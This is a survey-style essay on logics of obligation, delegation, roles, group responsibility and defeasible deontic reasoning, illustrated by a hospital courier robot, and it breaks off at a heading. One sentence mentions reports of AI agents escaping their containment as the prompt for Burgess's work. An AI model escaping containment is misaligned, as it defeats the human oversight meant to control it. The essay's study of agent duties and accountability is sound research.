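Kalala and colleagues state three properties of this system. Obligation-producing actions create the intended obligations, fulfilling an obligation ends it, and an obligation remains in force after any action that leaves it unfulfilled, which they call *persistence*. They prove that fulfilment ends obligations but omit the proof of persistence, which they describe as similar.

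The treatment of fulfilment looks wrong as written. Once R delivers the dose, in every new ideal situation the dose has not arrived. By the definition of obligation, it is then obligatory that the dose has *not* arrived. A corrected axiom could require only one ideal situation without the dose, which would be enough to end the original obligation.

With this correction, persistence would solve R's problem at the charging station. Accepting Ana's request is an obligation-producing action, while driving and charging are ordinary actions, so R still has to bring the dose. To check this at 21:40, R could use *regression*, a method that Kalala and colleagues extend to obligations. It works backwards through R's actions one at a time until the question concerns only the initial situation.

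But their system has no creditor, and an obligation ends only when it is fulfilled. If Ana released R at 21:50, R would still have to fetch the dose. Kalala and colleagues also leave violations to future work. They deliberately simplify earlier proposals that ranked situations from better to worse, although such rankings are often used to represent what an agent should do after a violation.

Reiter's method can handle Ana's release if the programmer applies it directly to Singh's records:

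*A commitment is in force after an action if and only if the action created it, or it was already in force and the action did not discharge, cancel or release it.*

Delegation and assignment can then end one record and create another with a new debtor or creditor. Under this rule, R's promise persists while R drives around and ends when Ana releases R. However, the rule treats the commitment as an ordinary fact, so R can no longer use deontic logic to infer a duty to collect the dose from its duty to deliver it. A program that needs to infer both how commitments change and what further duties follow from them would have to connect the records to a logic of obligation.

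### Asking someone else to do it

Suppose Ana still wants the dose at 21:50, and R asks Sam to carry it. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, examine what R would be responsible for after a request like this. Their logic has separate operators for states and actions:

- S(R, *d*) means that R is responsible for achieving the state *d*, in which the dose has arrived on time.
- T(R, carry) means that R is responsible for the action of carrying the dose.

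Neither formula requires R to do the work itself. If R acts through Sam, the formula is S(R, T(Sam, carry)), which means R is responsible for Sam being responsible for carrying the dose.

The operator S describes successful action, so S(R, *p*) implies *p*. The formula therefore implies T(Sam, carry), which means that Sam acquires responsibility for the carrying. A further axiom, based on the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, gives T(R, carry), so R keeps responsibility too.

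Norman and Reed point out that their axioms of delegation are incompatible with Belnap and Perloff's stit logic. Agents choose independently in stit logic, so one agent can never see to it that another agent sees to something.

The rule that S(R, *p*) implies *p* prevents S from representing a duty that is still open. If the dose has not arrived on time, S(R, *d*) is false, whatever R promised. Norman and Reed therefore place the open duty in a social commitment. In R's case, delegation would go as follows:

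1. R intends to be responsible for getting the dose carried, but cannot carry it itself.
2. R asks Sam to take responsibility for carrying it.
3. In the right social context, this request creates a commitment for Sam. Their example of such a context is an authority relation that both parties know about.
4. Sam adopts a plan for getting the dose carried and follows it.
5. When Sam has satisfied the request in this way, S(R, T(Sam, carry)) becomes true, and R is responsible for the carrying too.

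The fourth step uses the philosopher Charles Hamblin's idea of *wholehearted satisfaction*, which excludes accidental success. If a visitor happens to bring the dose while Sam is asleep, Mr Bell gets his medicine, but Sam has not wholeheartedly satisfied the request.

Sam may plan to ask another porter, and that request follows the same steps. If R wants Sam to carry the dose personally, it can restrict the request so that Sam must be responsible for carrying the dose and must not be responsible for anyone else's being responsible for carrying it.

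Requests to groups are harder to formalize. Suppose Ana tells R and Sam that at least one of them must bring the dose. The formula S(R, *d*) ∨ S(Sam, *d*) is too weak, because it leaves each free to assume that the other will do it. Norman and Reed make each responsible for the whole disjunction, so each has to take account of what the other is doing.

Norman and Reed also limit the responsibility a delegator retains. In their example, a psychiatric consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. Under one possible axiom, the consultant is responsible for the possibility that the family would be murdered. A stronger axiom would allow the consultant to be responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed think most legal systems would reject the stronger axiom, since the consultant may face a charge of negligence but hardly one of murder.

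Ana mainly needs to know whether she can still hold R to its promise after R asks Sam for help. Under Singh's 1999 rules, Sam can replace R as the debtor without her consent, even if she has good reason not to trust him. In the later version, delegation may suspend R's commitment, and R can reactivate it if Sam fails. Ana has better protection under Norman and Reed's logic, because R cannot end its responsibility by passing the work on. R should therefore check that Sam has set off.

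### Duties as tokens

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, apply similar ideas to systems where people work with agents based on large language models. They represent duties as *deontic tokens*, which they take from an international standard for describing distributed computer systems. A *burden* token represents an obligation, a *permit* token a permission and an *embargo* token a prohibition. Agents create, transfer and discharge tokens through speech acts, and the system records each transfer.

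They illustrate the scheme with the design of a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A software agent holds a permit to assess whether a patient is eligible and a burden to explain its recommendation. A physician holds the burden of deciding whether to enrol the patient, and an embargo prevents the software agents from making that decision. When the staff changes, the burden can pass to another physician. The software can monitor the tokens while it runs, for example by checking that a patient has consented before an agent receives a permit to read the patient's data.

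If R used this system, it could transfer its burden to Sam, and the system would record that Sam received it from R. The record makes it easy to find out who currently has to carry the dose. It doesn't settle whether R still owes Ana anything, whereas Norman and Reed's axiom makes R responsible whenever it successfully acts through Sam. The hospital would need another rule for that, perhaps one giving R a new burden to check on Sam. Milosevic and Rabhi hold that legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations for whom the agents act.

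An obligation can pass from R to Sam, but R's intention to bring the dose cannot, because Sam has to form his own. A complete record of transferred obligations therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone intends to deliver the dose.

### Can an agent receive a duty from outside?

Promise theory, which researchers first developed to model software that manages computers, starts from this gap between giving an order and getting a result. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, restates the theory for AI agents after reports that some had escaped their containment. The theory's basic principle is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." A promise here is any signal of what an agent intends to do. An *imposition* is an attempt to make another agent cooperate, by force, trickery or a claim of authority.

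Burgess compares an imposition to throwing a ball to someone who may be unable or unwilling to catch it. He concludes that nobody can enforce an obligation on an autonomous agent from outside, and that authority is a convention that depends on voluntary compliance. He also holds the agent that needs a service responsible for obtaining it. On this view, Ana should arrange a backup in case R fails.

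The principle fits accepted requests well. Ana's request gives R a duty only if R agrees to it. Similarly, R cannot promise Ana something on Sam's behalf. If Sam does not work for R, a program should wait for him to accept before recording him as the new debtor. Norman and Reed's third step works when a superior gives an order, but R has no authority over a porter.

However, Burgess's argument about enforcement doesn't show that imposed duties cannot exist. Agents can violate their obligations, so Sam may have a duty to carry the dose even if nobody can make him do it. The same is true of duties that agents accept voluntarily. R's promise doesn't guarantee that the dose will arrive, yet Ana has a complaint if R ignores the promise.

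Roles are a harder test for promise theory, because the hospital assigned R to its post and R never agreed to keep the trolley locked. A defender of the theory could reply that whoever takes a post promises to follow its rules. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022) similarly requires an agent to consent to a role before the role's norms apply to it. This reply works for a nurse who signed a contract, and her consent can cover duties that nobody mentioned when she signed.

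This approach works less well for R. John Locke thought that people must consent to be governed, but he counted living in a country as tacit consent. Singh reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this puts people who never consented in the same position as people who did, so the requirement makes no difference. If being installed on the ward counts as R's consent, every duty of its post is self-imposed by definition. If it doesn't count, R has no duty to lock the trolley, even though the rules of its post require it.

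Someone who obeys because of a threat has not consented in the sense that makes a promise binding. The American whom the British navy forced into service had a seaman's positional duties without ever agreeing to them. Burgess, by contrast, claims that people can accept authority only by consent, even under threat of force.

A programmer can accept Burgess's point about control and still include imposed duties. For each duty, the program can store whether the duty is in force and, separately, whether the agent has agreed to perform it. If the hospital assigns the delivery to Sam while his phone is switched off, he may have the duty under the hospital's rules, but R should not plan as if he were on his way.

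## How can a role be written as a source of duties?

Unlike its promise to Ana, R's trolley duty comes with the post of medicine courier. The simplest way to write a duty of this kind is a rule with two conditions, one about the post and one about the situation:

*If x holds role r and condition c obtains, then x ought to see to it that p.*

For the trolley, the rule is:

∀x (holds(x, courier) ∧ unattended → O[x stit: locked])

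The sign ∀x means "for every agent x". The rule does not mention R, but adding the fact holds(R, courier) lets R derive that it must lock the trolley whenever the trolley is unattended.

### A change of shift

At 07:00 R's shift ends and a second robot, R2, takes over. If the programmer had given the duty to R by name, R would still have it while charging in the basement, and R2 would have no duty to lock the trolley beside it. She would have to rewrite R's role duties at every change of shift without changing its promises. With the general rule, she only has to change the fact about who holds the post. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) gives the example of a club secretary who must send out the agenda a week before the annual meeting. The duty falls on whoever is secretary at the time.

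If R leaves the post at 06:58 and R2 starts at 07:00, nobody holds it for two minutes. The rule is still true during that time, but it gives nobody a duty to lock the trolley. The hospital can avoid this by keeping R in the post until R2 has taken over.

If R leaves the trolley unattended and unlocked at 07:00, R2 violates its duty as soon as it takes over, before it can do anything, because the trolley has to be locked at every unattended moment. A fairer rule would give a new courier one minute to lock a trolley it finds unlocked. The program should also store who held the post at each time, or it may record a violation by R2 when it was R who left the trolley unlocked at 06:50.

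### How logging on makes R2 the courier

R2 takes up the post by sending a message to the hospital's server. The message has this effect only because, under the hospital's rules, sending it counts as taking up the post. A *count-as rule* gives one act or fact the status of another within an institution, as when a signature counts as acceptance of a contract.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced a special conditional for such rules in 1996, which Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, restates. A ⇒ₕ B means "in institution h, A counts as B". If h is the hospital, the rule for R2 is:

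(R2 is on the rota ∧ R2 logs on) ⇒ₕ holds(R2, courier)

A second operator, written here as Recₕ, describes what the institution recognises. Recₕ*p* means that *p* is the case according to the hospital's rules. The hospital may recognise something false or fail to recognise something true. Two principles connect recognition with count-as rules:

- If A counts as B, then the hospital recognises that if A, then B.
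- If A counts as B and A is true, then the hospital recognises A.

The second principle implies that when R2 is on the rota and logs on, the hospital recognises that it has done both. By the first principle, the hospital also recognises that if R2 has done both, it is the courier. Recognition obeys an axiom like K, so the hospital recognises that R2 is the courier. If the hospital also recognises the trolley rule, then according to the hospital, R2 has the trolley duty. This does not settle whether the role binds R2 morally.

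When only one institution matters, Carmo allows the programmer to assume that whatever the institution recognises is true and to use an ordinary conditional. This would be enough for a single ward.

Exceptions need to go into the rule itself. Suppose the rule is "logging on counts as taking up the post". If R2 logs on during a software test, it has still logged on, so the two principles apply and the hospital recognises it as the courier. This happens even though, in Jones and Sergot's logic, the rule does not imply that "logging on during a software test counts as taking up the post". To exclude tests, the programmer should write "logging on outside a test counts as taking up the post".

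### Power, permission and ability

Jones and Sergot used count-as rules to analyse *institutional power*. An agent has the power to create a status if one of the agent's acts counts as creating it. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt mention officials who can marry two people, validate a will or appoint someone to a role. A shift supervisor has this kind of power if her entry in the rota counts as appointing a robot to a role.

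Power is different from permission. Suppose the hospital forbids supervisors to appoint a robot whose battery is below 20%, and a supervisor does it anyway. She has broken a rule, but the appointment is valid and the robot has to lock the trolley. Power is also different from practical ability. A visitor who finds the supervisor's screen unlocked can type the same entry, but this does not appoint anyone.

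Sileno observes in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally treat permission and power to perform an action as the same thing. In such a system, the forbidden appointment would fail, which might leave nobody with the trolley duty that night. A hospital might still prefer this for some appointments, but it should make that choice deliberately.

Jones and colleagues criticise programs that simplify a social concept before anyone has analysed it. One model they discuss represents power by listing who has it. For example, any professor can place a student under an obligation to write a conference paper. The list leaves out what it means to exercise the power. They make a similar complaint about role-based access control, a method of deciding what each user may do on a computer system. An influential model of it introduces roles as sets of permissions but also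 describes them in terms of tasks and responsibilities. The difference matters for R because a table of permissions can record that the courier may open the trolley, but not that the courier must lock it afterwards.

### One robot in two posts

Suppose the hospital gives R two posts tonight, courier and witness, and the form for a controlled drug needs a signature from each. The simple pattern gives R the same obligation twice, O[R stit: the form is signed], so R could meet both with one signature.

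Carmo, partly drawing on joint work with Olga Pacheco, adds the role to the description of the action. E(x:r, *p*) means "x, acting in role r, brings it about that *p*". An obligation on a role is then an obligation on everyone who holds it:

O_r *p* means: for every x who holds r, O E(x:r, *p*)

R now has two different obligations, O E(R:courier, signed) and O E(R:witness, signed). If it signs as courier, it still has to sign as witness. However, these formulas allow R to sign twice, which would defeat the purpose of having a witness. The hospital can prevent this by declaring the two roles incompatible, which Carmo and Pacheco's formal language can express.

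The role also affects what an agent may do and who pays if something goes wrong. In Carmo's example, a company administrator may drive the company's car on duty but perhaps not on holiday. The company will probably pay for damage from an accident only if the administrator was on duty at the time. Separating roles in this way does not resolve conflicts between their duties.

R also needs a rule for deciding which role it is acting in when it signs. Carmo considers several count-as rules for this:

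- Certain acts always belong to a role. A notary who signs a legal document acts as a notary.
- The place can decide. Whatever a company's president does inside its building counts as an act of the president.
- An act counts as performed in every role the agent holds.
- An act counts as performed in a role only if the role permits it.

Under the third rule, R's single signature would again satisfy both duties. The fourth rule would have a worse consequence if the hospital used it alone, because an act forbidden to the courier would never count as the courier's act. R could then never break the prohibition, and the hospital could disown whatever R did wrong.

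It would be safer for R to state its role clearly before each signature, as in another of Carmo's examples, where someone shows proof of owning a building before signing the document that sells it. But the action operator E describes a single state, so it can't express this order. Carmo therefore suggests combining it with dynamic logic, which describes what holds after an action.

His operator also creates a problem for standard deontic logic. Suppose R ought to bring it about that Sam locks the trolley. If R succeeds, Sam locks it, so by inheritance Sam ought to lock it, even if nobody has given him that duty. Carmo avoids this with an obligation operator that lacks inheritance. Since inheritance follows from axiom K and necessitation, he has to give up at least one. Without K, R would need another way to derive its duty to collect Mr Bell's dose from its duty to deliver it.

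### What the hospital itself owes

An organisation can have duties of its own. Carmo and Pacheco argue that attributing obligations to a set of agents requires a new agent, which they call an *institutionalised agent*. A hospital is an example, since it continues to exist as its staff changes. It cannot act directly, so it needs rules that connect it to its posts. Carmo describes two kinds:

- *Representation*: what someone brings about as the holder of a certain post counts as brought about by the organisation.
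- *Distribution*: if the organisation ought to bring something about, the holder of a certain post ought to bring it about.

Duties pass from the organisation to its posts, and the people in those posts can create new duties for the organisation, for example by signing contracts.

These rules would help if R broke down at 21:30, since a replacement does not inherit R's own promise to Ana. If R was representing the hospital when it accepted Ana's request, the hospital owes her the dose. Under the distribution rule, this duty falls to the courier's post, and the replacement acquires it by logging on. Even if there is no replacement, Ana has a claim against the hospital.

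Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, are more concerned with failures. On their account, an agent that takes on a role declares itself ready to respond to the role's obligations, but this does not guarantee that it can fulfil them. They criticise systems that keep sending the same obligation to an agent that has failed to fulfil it, even when the cause of the failure is outside the agent's control.

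To remedy this, Baldoni and colleagues record accountability separately. A(x, y, r, u) means that once condition r holds, y may ask x for an account of u and x must provide it. Suppose R is accountable for the trolley to the nurse in charge. This accountability obliges R to explain why the trolley is open, so that if the lock is broken, the nurse can have it repaired. It does not itself oblige R to lock the trolley. Baldoni and colleagues also require every agent with an accountability to have accepted a matching responsibility.

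### Assigning duties while the system runs

Derakhshan and colleagues describe a system that applies role rules as agents come and go. It works in four steps:

1. Before the system starts, its designers write the rights, duties and sanctions of each role as conditional rules.
2. When an agent joins, the system gives it a main role according to its first action.
3. If a later action changes the agent's role, the system updates the role immediately.
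4. After each action or event, the system checks the rules and assigns any new duties to the agents who currently hold the relevant roles.

R2 would become courier by logging on at 07:00. If a nurse walked away from the trolley at 07:15, the system would give R2 the duty to lock it. The system also keeps a list of approaching deadlines and checks the rules when a deadline passes.

The designers have to decide how much information to put into a role and how much into the conditions of its rules. In an auction, a member of the institution has to pay if it has made the highest bid, the auctioneer has accepted that bid and the auction has closed. The designers could use the broad role "member" and write the rest as conditions, or define the narrow role "successful bidder", whose holders always have to pay.

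Defining many narrow roles takes more work in advance but leaves less to calculate while the system runs. A single broad role gives each agent a large and possibly conflicting set of duties, which slows its decisions. The role of courier seems about the right breadth for R. A narrower role, such as "courier with an unattended trolley", would begin and end whenever a nurse came or went.

In this design the central system works out the duties and reports them to the agents. The rules stay fixed during operation, so the hospital could not add one mid-shift. Derakhshan and colleagues intend the method for agents that other teams designed and that may break the rules. They assume that the system's own agents always comply. R can miss deadlines, so it counts as an outside agent even if the hospital owns it. The article sets out an architecture and leaves its evaluation to future work.

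### Who must act and who must answer

So far each duty has fallen on one agent at a time. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, point out that "the group should achieve *p*" does not say who has to act or who is to blame if nobody does. They distinguish three sets of agents:

- the *addressees*, to whom the norm applies;
- the *actors*, who have to do what it requires;
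- the *responsibles*, who have to make sure that the norm is upheld and may face sanctions if it is not.

For example, children under 16 have to attend school. They are the addressees and actors of this duty, but their parents are the responsible parties. When a removal company agrees to move a piano and hires a specialist to do it, the company is the addressee and the responsible party, while the specialist is the actor.

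Aldewereld and colleagues classify group norms by who must act and who must answer, using everyday examples:

| Who must act | Individuals answer | A representative answers | The group answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each member | Reviewers must return their reviews on time | Employees must do a task, and management takes the blame if it goes wrong | Each child must clean a worktable, or the whole class misses its break |
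| A representative | The group leader must submit a report by noon, or each student fails | The secretary must take correct minutes, and the chairman answers for them | The child who broke a flowerpot must confess, or the whole class misses its break |
| The members together | Groups of more than three children may not enter a shop together | PhD students must pack their supervisor's things, and the supervisor takes the blame if they do not | The children must clean the classroom together, or the whole class misses its break |

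Some of these distinctions are weak. For example, it is not obvious why the students who fail answer as individuals while the children who miss their break answer as a group. But it is useful to distinguish who must act from who must answer for the action. If R and R2 both work on the ward, the hospital can require each to lock its own trolley and make the nurse in charge answer for both.

Aldewereld and colleagues liken acting to forward-looking responsibility and answering to backward-looking responsibility. This does not quite fit their own definition of the responsibles, such as parents, who have a prospective duty to *make sure* that their child goes to school and may also face a penalty afterwards. A program should therefore store the duty to supervise separately from liability for failure. It should also store the counterparty, which the paper's norms do not explicitly include.

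### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Responsibility can also be defined by what agents can prevent, without reference to roles. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) calls a group *forward responsible* for an outcome if the group has a strategy that guarantees the outcome will not happen and no smaller part of the group has one. The members must be able to follow the strategy with the information they have, so each must act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. A group is *backward responsible* if the outcome has happened and the group had such a strategy at some earlier point.

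Their main example is the death of a king. Four guests have access to his wine, first N and E, then W and S. N and E carry 1 and 3 grams of poison, while W and S carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. One gram of antidote cancels one gram of poison, but 4 grams of either is fatal. None of the guests knows what the others do, and all four add what they are carrying. This leaves 4 grams of antidote in the wine, and the king dies.

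None of the guests could have guaranteed the king's survival alone. W and S could have done it together if W had added the antidote and S had not, because the wine would then have contained at most 3 grams of antidote or 1 gram of poison. The other responsible groups are N and S, E and S, and the trio N, E and W. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the *Shapley value* to divide responsibility among individuals. It averages the difference each person makes over every order in which the four could join a group. S receives half the responsibility and the others one sixth each.

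They state a theorem that a group is backward responsible for an outcome exactly when it was forward responsible at some point in the history that led to it. Brian Logan, one of the paper's authors, repeated the claim in an abstract for the Computational Agent Responsibility project's 2023 workshop. The result is not very surprising, because the backward definition is almost the forward definition applied to an earlier moment. The theorem does not make a courier backward responsible on Wednesday for a parcel due on Friday, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

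The theorem also depends on how one reads the condition about smaller groups. Suppose that at 21:20 only R can enter the pharmacy and only Sam can open a fire door on the way to the ward. Together they can guarantee that Mr Bell's dose arrives on time, so the pair is forward responsible for the dose being late. At 21:30 Ana wedges the door open for the night. R can now deliver the dose without Sam, but does not, and the dose is late.

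The paper's definition of backward responsibility excludes a group if part of it could have prevented the outcome at *any* point in the history. R could have done so at 21:30, so the pair is not backward responsible, although it was forward responsible at 21:20. A later formula in the paper compares groups only at the same moment, and with that version the equivalence holds.

Even so, an agent may have the power to prevent an outcome without having a duty to prevent it. Sam may be just as able as R to bring the dose, but only R promised to. An agent may also have a duty it cannot fulfil. The courier's post requires a locked trolley even on a night when the lock is broken, unless the hospital adopts a rule that its posts never require the impossible. Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave organisational obligations and role-responsibility to future work.

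They do suggest using the strategic notion in design to check whether an organisation has given its tasks to agents who can perform them. At 21:50, the task of delivering both items would pass this check if it were given to R and Sam, but not if it were given to R alone.

### Obligations that only the group has

The hospital might therefore oblige R and Sam jointly to deliver both items. Carmo thinks such an obligation must create obligations on individual agents, because otherwise nobody would know who may face punishment if the group fails. But giving each member the whole task can be absurd. If a football team ought to score five goals, it does not follow that every player ought to score five. Saying only that *some* member has the duty is too weak, because it does not identify which one.

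For a group that always acts together, Carmo proposes that each member ought to bring it about that *the group* achieves the result, or at least ought to try. The duty to try is better for R, because R cannot guarantee that Sam will help.

In an abstract for the Computational Agent Responsibility project's workshop, Hein Duijf, a philosopher at Utrecht University, discusses an established deontic logic that can describe every combination of actions, omissions, abilities and obligations of finitely many individual agents. He reports that no set of conditions on individuals in this logic can explain the facts about collective obligations, which limits how far these obligations can be reduced to individual ones.

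An invented example shows how this can happen under Horty's theory, in which an agent ought to do whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. R and Sam each choose the north or the south corridor without knowing what the other will choose. On Monday, each corridor has a heavy bed to move, and moving either bed takes both R and Sam. On Tuesday, somebody has to inspect each corridor.

| Night | Value if they choose the same corridor | Value if they choose different corridors |
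| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 |

On both nights, the better corridor for R depends on where Sam goes, and vice versa, so neither choice dominates for either of them. Each therefore has the same individual options and obligations on both nights, and neither is obliged to go north or to go south. As a pair, however, they ought to choose the same corridor on Monday and different corridors on Tuesday. A complete list of what R and Sam can do and ought to do individually therefore does not determine what they ought to do as a pair.

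A defender of individual obligations could reply that the list leaves out relevant facts about individuals, such as what each knows about the beds or whether each ought to phone the other. Duijf's result applies only to what one logic can express, so an explanation may still be possible in a richer language. Carmo's proposal does not provide one, because each member's obligation already mentions what the group does.

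A programmer should therefore write the pair's obligation explicitly and use it to assign tasks. On Tuesday, the hospital could assign the north corridor to the courier's post and the south corridor to the porter's. R and Sam would then each have a duty they could fulfil without knowing where the other had gone.

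## What should the agent conclude when duties conflict or have been broken?

At 21:50 R has a promise to keep and an urgent call to answer, but has time for only one. In standard deontic logic, these two duties produce either a contradiction or an instruction that R cannot follow. The usual remedy is to treat duties as conclusions of rules with exceptions, so that one duty can override another. R then needs to determine which duty overrides the other and what it still owes Ana.

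### Rules that allow exceptions

In a defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception blocks it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, work with a version that includes obligations and permissions, called defeasible deontic logic. Its building blocks are:

- *Facts*, such as "R accepted Ana's request".
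- *Strict rules*, written A → B, which have no exceptions. Anything on the ward is in the hospital.
- *Defeasible rules*. A ⇒ₒ B makes B obligatory when A holds, and A ⇒ₚ B makes B permitted.
- *Defeaters*, written A ⇝ B, which can block the opposite of B but cannot establish B itself.
- A *priority relation*, where r > s means that rule r is stronger than rule s.

Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules to keep the system simple. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out that defeaters are useful for exceptions, and for exceptions to exceptions. If Ana releases R from its promise, a defeater can remove the duty to deliver the dose without forbidding R from delivering it.

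The operator ⊗ links an obligation to the one that applies if the agent violates it. The rule A ⇒ₒ b ⊗ c means that b is obligatory when A holds, and that c becomes obligatory if the agent fails to do b. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer who receives an invoice must pay within 7 days. If she does not, she must pay 5% interest, and if she fails to do that too, 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has complied with this chain, but to a lower degree. If the contract had three separate rules instead, she would have violated two of them.

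*Thou Shalt is not You Will* similarly treats a violation as legal but less than ideal if the agent compensates for it. It also allows for duties that respond to a violation without compensating for it, and R's duty to tell Ana about a late dose seems to be one of these. If R wastes an hour and then messages her, it has still broken its promise. A program that uses ⊗ for this duty should therefore record the missed delivery separately.

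### When R may draw a conclusion

A rule is *applicable* when the facts in its condition are given and R has derived any obligations or permissions the condition mentions. A condition can also require that something is *not* obligatory, which R establishes by showing that the attempt to derive the obligation fails. For a rule to be applicable at a later link in a chain, R must also have derived every earlier obligation in the chain, and each of those obligations must have gone unmet.

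R may then conclude that *q* is obligatory if this is already a given fact, or if it meets three conditions:

1. The given facts do not include that *q* is not obligatory, that ¬*q* is obligatory or that ¬*q* is permitted.
2. At least one applicable rule makes *q* obligatory.
3. Every rule for ¬*q* either fails to apply or loses to a stronger applicable rule for *q*. If the rule for ¬*q* is a permission or a defeater, only a rule that makes *q* obligatory can beat it.

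Governatori and colleagues prove that R can never derive both O*q* and O¬*q* if the given facts do not conflict and the priorities contain no cycles. They also show that a computer can work out all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

The logic is sceptical, so if two applicable rules conflict and neither is stronger, R derives neither obligation. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Until someone ranks the rules, an ambulance driver has no duty either to enter or to stay out. Both are permitted in the weak sense that the driver cannot derive a prohibition on either. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins examine whether a logic for legal reasoning should derive permissions from conflicting norms at all.

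### The conflict at 21:50

Let *d* now mean that R itself delivers Mr Bell's dose by 22:00, *u* that R delivers the urgent item by 22:00, and *t* that R tells Ana the dose will be late. The programmer writes one rule for each delivery and ranks the second higher:

- Dose rule: accepted ⇒ₒ *d* ⊗ *t*
- Urgent rule: called ⇒ₒ *u*

This does not resolve the conflict. Priorities matter only between rules with opposite conclusions, and *u* is not the negation of *d*. R therefore derives both O*d* and O*u*, just as it would without the ranking. The programmer has to add a rule that connects the two deliveries, where "clash" means that R cannot make both on time:

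- Give-way rule: called, clash ⇒ₒ ¬*d*

She ranks the give-way rule above the dose rule. R can now reason as follows:

1. The facts are that R accepted Ana's request, that the doctor called, and that the deliveries clash.
2. The urgent rule is applicable and there is no rule for ¬*u*, so R derives O*u*.
3. The dose rule supports *d*, but the give-way rule supports ¬*d* and no rule for *d* is stronger. R therefore cannot derive O*d*.
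4. The only rule against ¬*d* is the dose rule, which is weaker than the give-way rule. R therefore derives O¬*d*.

R has to take the urgent item and ought not to deliver the dose by 22:00. If *d* still meant that the dose *arrives* by 22:00, rather than that R delivers it by then, Sam would violate O¬*d* by carrying the dose to the ward for R.

A hospital that preferred the dose could write the opposite rule (accepted, clash ⇒ₒ ¬*u*) and rank it above the urgent rule. If it wrote both rules but no priorities, R would have no duty to make either delivery.

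### Does R have to tell Ana?

The dose rule contains a duty to tell Ana as the second link of its chain, but R cannot derive it in this case. Under the published conditions, a later link applies only if R has derived every earlier obligation and left it unmet, and R has not derived O*d*. So R owes Ana a message if it wastes the last half-hour but not if it answers an urgent call, although she needs to know in both cases that the dose will be late.

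The same condition gives the right answer in other situations. If Ana releases R from its promise, nobody needs to tell her that the dose will be late. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use a similar chain for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube around a grid. The cube must stay out of the central cell, and if it enters, it must leave. A green sign permits it to enter, and this permission outranks the chain, so neither the prohibition nor the duty to leave applies.

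For the ward, the programmer needs an extra rule:

- Message rule: accepted, not released, ¬O*d* ⇒ₒ *t*

Governatori and colleagues allow ¬O*d* in the condition of a rule, and R satisfies that condition at step 3. R therefore has to tell Ana as soon as it works out that the dose must wait. The condition "not released" prevents R from sending a message she does not need. A simpler rule, ¬*d* ⇒ₒ *t*, would also require R to tell Ana, but only after the deadline passes, when ¬*d* becomes a fact and Ana has already waited for nothing.

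The chain also has a timing problem when no urgent call comes. Under the published conditions, an obligation counts as unmet if the facts do not include its fulfilment. At 21:10 R has a duty to deliver the dose but has not yet done so, so R would already have to tell Ana that it will be late. The programmer can avoid this by applying the second link only when the facts include ¬*d*.

With that correction, an R that misses the deadline through its own delay derives both O*d* and O*t*, which brings back the pragmatic oddity. *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (2022) accepts that both obligations can be in force and objects only to combining them into one. It discusses a proposal to combine two obligations only if R derived neither from a violation of the other. R derived O*t* from its failure to deliver, so the two would remain separate.

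### Reasons as defaults

John Horty's theory of what an agent ought to do is based on comparing the values of its actions. He takes a different approach to conflicts in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), where he represents reasons as default rules, some of which have priority over others. Ana's accepted request is a reason for R to deliver the dose, and the doctor's call is a reason for R to deliver the urgent item.

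A default is *triggered* when its condition holds. It is *defeated* when a stronger default is also triggered and, given the facts, their conclusions can't both hold. The agent looks for a stable set of defaults to act on, which contains every triggered default that is neither defeated nor in conflict with the rest of the set.

Horty's definition makes the give-way rule unnecessary. The programmer only has to include the fact that R cannot make both deliveries, ¬(*d* ∧ *u*). Both defaults are triggered at 21:50. Together, *u* and ¬(*d* ∧ *u*) imply ¬*d*, so if the urgent call has priority, it defeats the promise and R ought to deliver the urgent item.

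If neither default has priority, there are two stable sets, one for each delivery. Horty considers two ways to derive obligations from them. In the first, R ought to do whatever at least one set supports, so it has two duties but cannot fulfil both. In the second, R ought to do only what both sets support, so it has a duty to deliver one item or the other. Either result is more useful to R than the sceptical answer, which leaves it with no duty to deliver anything.

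Horty's earlier work used a logic designed specifically for obligations. *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* (1997) compares that method with adding standard deontic principles to an existing logic of defaults, such as Raymond Reiter's, and recommends the second.

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, build on the connection between norms and defaults but put the exceptions into each rule. In one of their examples, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes worn in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. Similarly, R's dose rule could require R to deliver on time "unless a doctor has called and R cannot make both deliveries". The rule would then not apply at 21:50, and R's only duty would be to deliver the urgent item.

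Piazza and Sabatini's logic is credulous, meaning that R accepts any obligation that belongs to at least one maximal consistent set. They argue that a sceptical agent would reject too many obligations. But a credulous R may end up with several sets and will then need another way to choose between them.

They also show that adding a new norm never removes an existing obligation from every set. If the hospital writes the dose rule in January without an exception and adds the urgent rule in June, at least one set still contains O*d*, however the hospital words the new rule. The programmer has to add the exception to the dose rule itself, whereas in defeasible deontic logic she could leave that rule unchanged and write a stronger one. This makes exceptions harder to maintain in a hospital where different departments write the rules.

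### Duties that depend on beliefs

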